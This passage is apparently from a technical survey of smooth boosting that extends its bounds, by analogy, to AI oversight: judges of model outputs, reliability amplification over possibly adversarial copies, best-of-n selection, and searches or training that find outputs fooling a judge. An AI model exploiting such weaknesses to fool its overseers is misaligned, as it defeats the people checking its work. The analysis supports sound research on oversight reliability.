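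The booster also has to draw fresh inputs instead of using a stored training set. A distribution on 10,000 stored strings is very far from uniform on all 2¹⁰⁰ strings, even if the 10,000 have equal weights. AdaBoost reweights a stored set, so Jackson did not know how to prove the result with it.

He used an early booster by Freund that is only loosely smooth. It stops when its estimate of the density is too low, which keeps the true density above about ε³/171. With a target error of 5%, an input may have up to about 1.4 million times its uniform share of the weight, whereas SmoothBoost allows at most 20 times. The looser limit is still polynomial in 1/ε, which is enough for the proof, but the search takes longer when the weights are less even. Klivans and Servedio later made the algorithm substantially faster by using Impagliazzo's construction, which keeps the distributions closer to uniform.

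For the tax formula and a target error of 5%, Jackson's version takes at most 1,718 rounds. It outputs a majority vote of parities, whose accuracy is guaranteed only for inputs drawn from the uniform distribution.

### Weak learners for bounded reweightings

Two papers from 2026 state more exactly what a smooth booster requires. Feldman's boosting theorem assumes a weak learner that works on every distribution. Diakonikolas and colleagues, who use the theorem for the multi-index models described earlier, point out that its proof only requires the learner to succeed on distributions obtained by rejecting some draws from the original and accepting at least a fraction ε of them.

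Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models*, write these distributions as

D′(x, y) = w(x, y) · D(x, y),

where w lies between 0 and 1/ε and has an average of 1 under D. This is the definition of a κ-smooth distribution with κ = ε, applied to a whole population instead of a stored set.

They also allow inputs for which no such cap exists. A distribution Q is (q, σ)-smooth relative to P if every event E satisfies

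Q(E) ≤ P(E)^(1/q)/σ.

When q = 1, this condition is the ordinary weight limit, with σ = κ. With q = 2 and σ of about 0.61, it holds when P is a standard Gaussian and Q is the same Gaussian shifted by one standard deviation, even though the ratio of Q's density to P's has no upper limit. An event with probability 0.01% under P then has probability at most 1.65% under Q. If a booster reweights Q by factors of up to 1/ε, the same condition holds with σε in place of σ.

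Like the earlier weak learner, this one divides the space, but it uses thin strips. Within almost all of the strips that matter, the inputs look nearly Gaussian in every direction the strip does not constrain, and the learner fits a separate rule in each strip. The number of strips does not depend on the number of coordinates.

### From weak learners to judges

Some overseers of AI systems may be in a similar position to these weak learners. Suppose a person or a second model judges a system's outputs, and tests show that the judge is right on 98% of ordinary ones. The judge could do far worse on outputs that someone selected because it gets them wrong. The theorems on smooth boosting concern labelled examples, so applying them to a judge of AI outputs is an analogy. The bounds below follow from the definitions, not from measurements of real judges.

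Alignment researchers have discussed another way to make an unreliable agent more reliable by voting, called reliability amplification. It assumes that, whatever the question, the agent is adversarial with a small probability ε on each run and trustworthy otherwise. Three copies of the agent discuss the question, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for the proposals it approves of, and a proposal with the most approvals wins.

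With ε = 1%, two or more copies are adversarial about 0.03% of the time, and exactly one is adversarial about 2.9% of the time. When exactly one is adversarial, the outcome depends on how well the two trustworthy copies recognise a bad proposal. If the bad proposal wins a third of the time, as it would in a random draw, the overall failure rate stays at about 1%. If it wins a tenth of the time, the rate falls to about 0.3%.

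The scheme depends on each copy's failures having little to do with which question it is asked. On a question where each copy fails 60% of the time, at least two of the three fail about 65% of the time, so the vote does worse than a single copy. When a question has many good answers, the trustworthy copies also have to agree on one. A much more capable adversarial copy could also steer the discussion.

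Boosting is meant for a judge that makes the same mistakes every time it sees the same cases. It requires a new judge that does better on a mix containing more of the cases the first judge gets wrong.

### Why a fixed judge gains nothing

Suppose a judge's verdict on each case is fixed and the judge is wrong on a fraction β of ordinary cases. Then it is wrong on at most β/κ of a κ-smooth mix, by the same calculation that limits corrupted examples to η/κ of the weight. For a judge with a 2% error rate, the bound takes the following values.

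| κ | Largest possible error on the mix | Smallest possible advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary cases) | 2% | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 40% | 0.10 |
| 0.04 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.02 | 100% | −0.50 |

This judge is a good weak rule even on fairly unusual mixes, but boosting cannot improve it, because it gives the same verdicts in every round.

The bounds are consistent with this. The judge is guaranteed an advantage of 0.1 only if κ is at least 0.05. At κ = 0.05, the guaranteed upper bound on the majority vote's error is just under 5%, which is worse than the judge's own 2%. Moving the voting threshold, as in the proof of the densest hard-core measures, halves the error bound to κ/2. That bound falls to 2% only when κ is 0.04, where the judge may be no better than a coin toss.

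Getting below 2% error requires a judging process that produces different rules for different mixes. Suppose the target is 1%, with κ = 0.01. The first rule gets 2% of all cases wrong, so the limit allows a mix made up entirely of those cases. For an advantage of 0.1, the next rule would have to be right on at least 60% of that mix. A person who studies those cases with better guidance, or a model retrained on them, might manage this, but the judge's record on ordinary cases is no evidence that either would.

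A panel of different judges can also supply the variety. Suppose three fixed judges are each wrong on 2% of cases, and no two are wrong on the same case. A majority vote is then right on every case. On any mix of cases, the judges' error rates add up to at most 100%, so at least one judge is right on at least two thirds of the mix. But if all three are wrong on the same 1% of cases, no weighting of their votes can correct those cases. Judges trained on similar data may well share many errors, which cannot be detected by counting the judges.

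### Choosing the best of n outputs

Using a judge to select outputs also changes the mix of cases. In best-of-n sampling, a developer draws n outputs from a model for the same prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest. The kept output can belong to a given set of outputs only if at least one of the n draws does, which has probability at most n times the set's ordinary share. Best-of-n sampling is therefore a bounded reweighting with κ = 1/n, whatever scores the judge gives.

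Suppose 1% of ordinary outputs are bad but get a high score from the judge. With n = 16, at most 16% of the selected outputs are of this kind. The exact worst case is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or 14.9%. It occurs when these bad outputs are equally common for every prompt and the judge scores them above all others.

| n | Bound from κ = 1/n | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 4 | 4% | 3.9% |
| 16 | 16% | 14.9% |
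| 64 | 64% | 47.4% |
| 256 | no bound | 92.4% |

The result can be much better than this. If the judge is wrong about every output for 1% of the prompts and right about all other outputs, selection leaves the error rate at 1%.

The share of bad outputs among those selected also depends on the form of the verdict. Suppose the judge only approves or rejects, it approves half of all outputs for every prompt, and the developer picks at random among the approved ones. If bad outputs that the judge approves are 1% of the total, they are 2% of the approved outputs and so 2% of those selected, however large n is. A detailed score is riskier in this respect because the outputs that the judge overrates most rank highest.

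When one reweighting follows another, the limits on how much each can increase an example's share multiply. Best-of-16 sampling can increase an output's share by a factor of up to 16, and a booster with κ = 0.1 can then increase it by a factor of up to 10, so some outputs may have up to 160 times their ordinary share. If the judge errs on 1% of ordinary cases, the bound on its error rate after both reweightings is 160%, which is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%.

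An unrestricted search for outputs that fool the judge has no limit on the weight it can put on a single output. If even one output fools the judge on a prompt, the search may find it and return it every time. A judge with an error rate of one in a million on ordinary mixes of cases could therefore be wrong on every output it is given.

Training a model to get high scores from the judge can fall between these cases. Some training methods penalise the relative entropy of the new model's outputs from the original's. If this stays at or below 1 nat, a kind of output that originally had a probability of 1% can rise to at most about 36%. Without some limit, training can move as far from ordinary outputs as a direct search can.

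### Where the labels would come from

Boosting requires correct labels to determine which cases should gain weight. Jackson's learner can even get the correct label of any input it constructs. In AI oversight, correct labels are often missing, and people use an imperfect judge because a reliable answer is too expensive or nobody can give one.

The judge's own verdicts cannot replace them. Suppose a developer uses the first judge's verdicts as labels and every retrained judge reproduces them. Every judge then appears perfect, and the booster soon stops with zero training error. The final vote repeats all the first judge's mistakes. The misjudged cases lose weight as fast as the others, so later judges are never trained on a mix in which those cases are more common.

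Careful audits of some cases could supply better labels, but a small κ means many audits. A case's weight depends on its label, so the developer has to audit even the cases that the booster then rejects. If each retraining needs 500 cases and κ is 0.01, filtering can take 50,000 audits per round. Reusing a stored set of audited cases avoids new audits each round, but the set has to be large, because a judge with a 2% error rate gets only about 20 of every 1,000 cases wrong, which is little to learn from.

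The audits must also be very accurate. If 1% of the audited cases have wrong labels, those cases could make up the entire mix at κ = 0.01.

Relabelling changes the labels but leaves the inputs at their ordinary frequencies, so it would suit a judge that handles only familiar cases. It still needs correct labels. If the labels are correct, even a round in which retraining fails would yield a hard-core measure for the judges that the retraining can produce.

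### An adversary who arrives after training

Even after a successful run, the final vote can be wrong on nearly a κ share of the cases, and we cannot tell from the guarantee which ones. Freund's booster, which Jackson's algorithm uses, gives very little weight to inputs that almost all the earlier rules got wrong, and the final vote will probably get them wrong too. There are few such inputs, so they barely reduce the average accuracy, but an adversary can look for them.

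If the vote is wrong on 5% of ordinary cases, an adversary who tries cases at random needs 20 attempts on average to find an error. Best-of-16 sampling against this vote could return a misjudged output 56% of the time. At an error rate of 0.1%, the adversary needs 1,000 attempts on average, which may be easy to make with an automated search. An adversary who can examine the rules may need far fewer.

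Reducing κ from 0.05 to 0.001 therefore makes random search take only fifty times as long, and it requires the retrained judges to beat guessing on mixes in which some cases have 1,000 times their ordinary share. The developer could also add the adversary's successful cases to the training data and boost again. The new guarantee would apply to the enlarged mix, and the adversary could then search for errors in the new vote.
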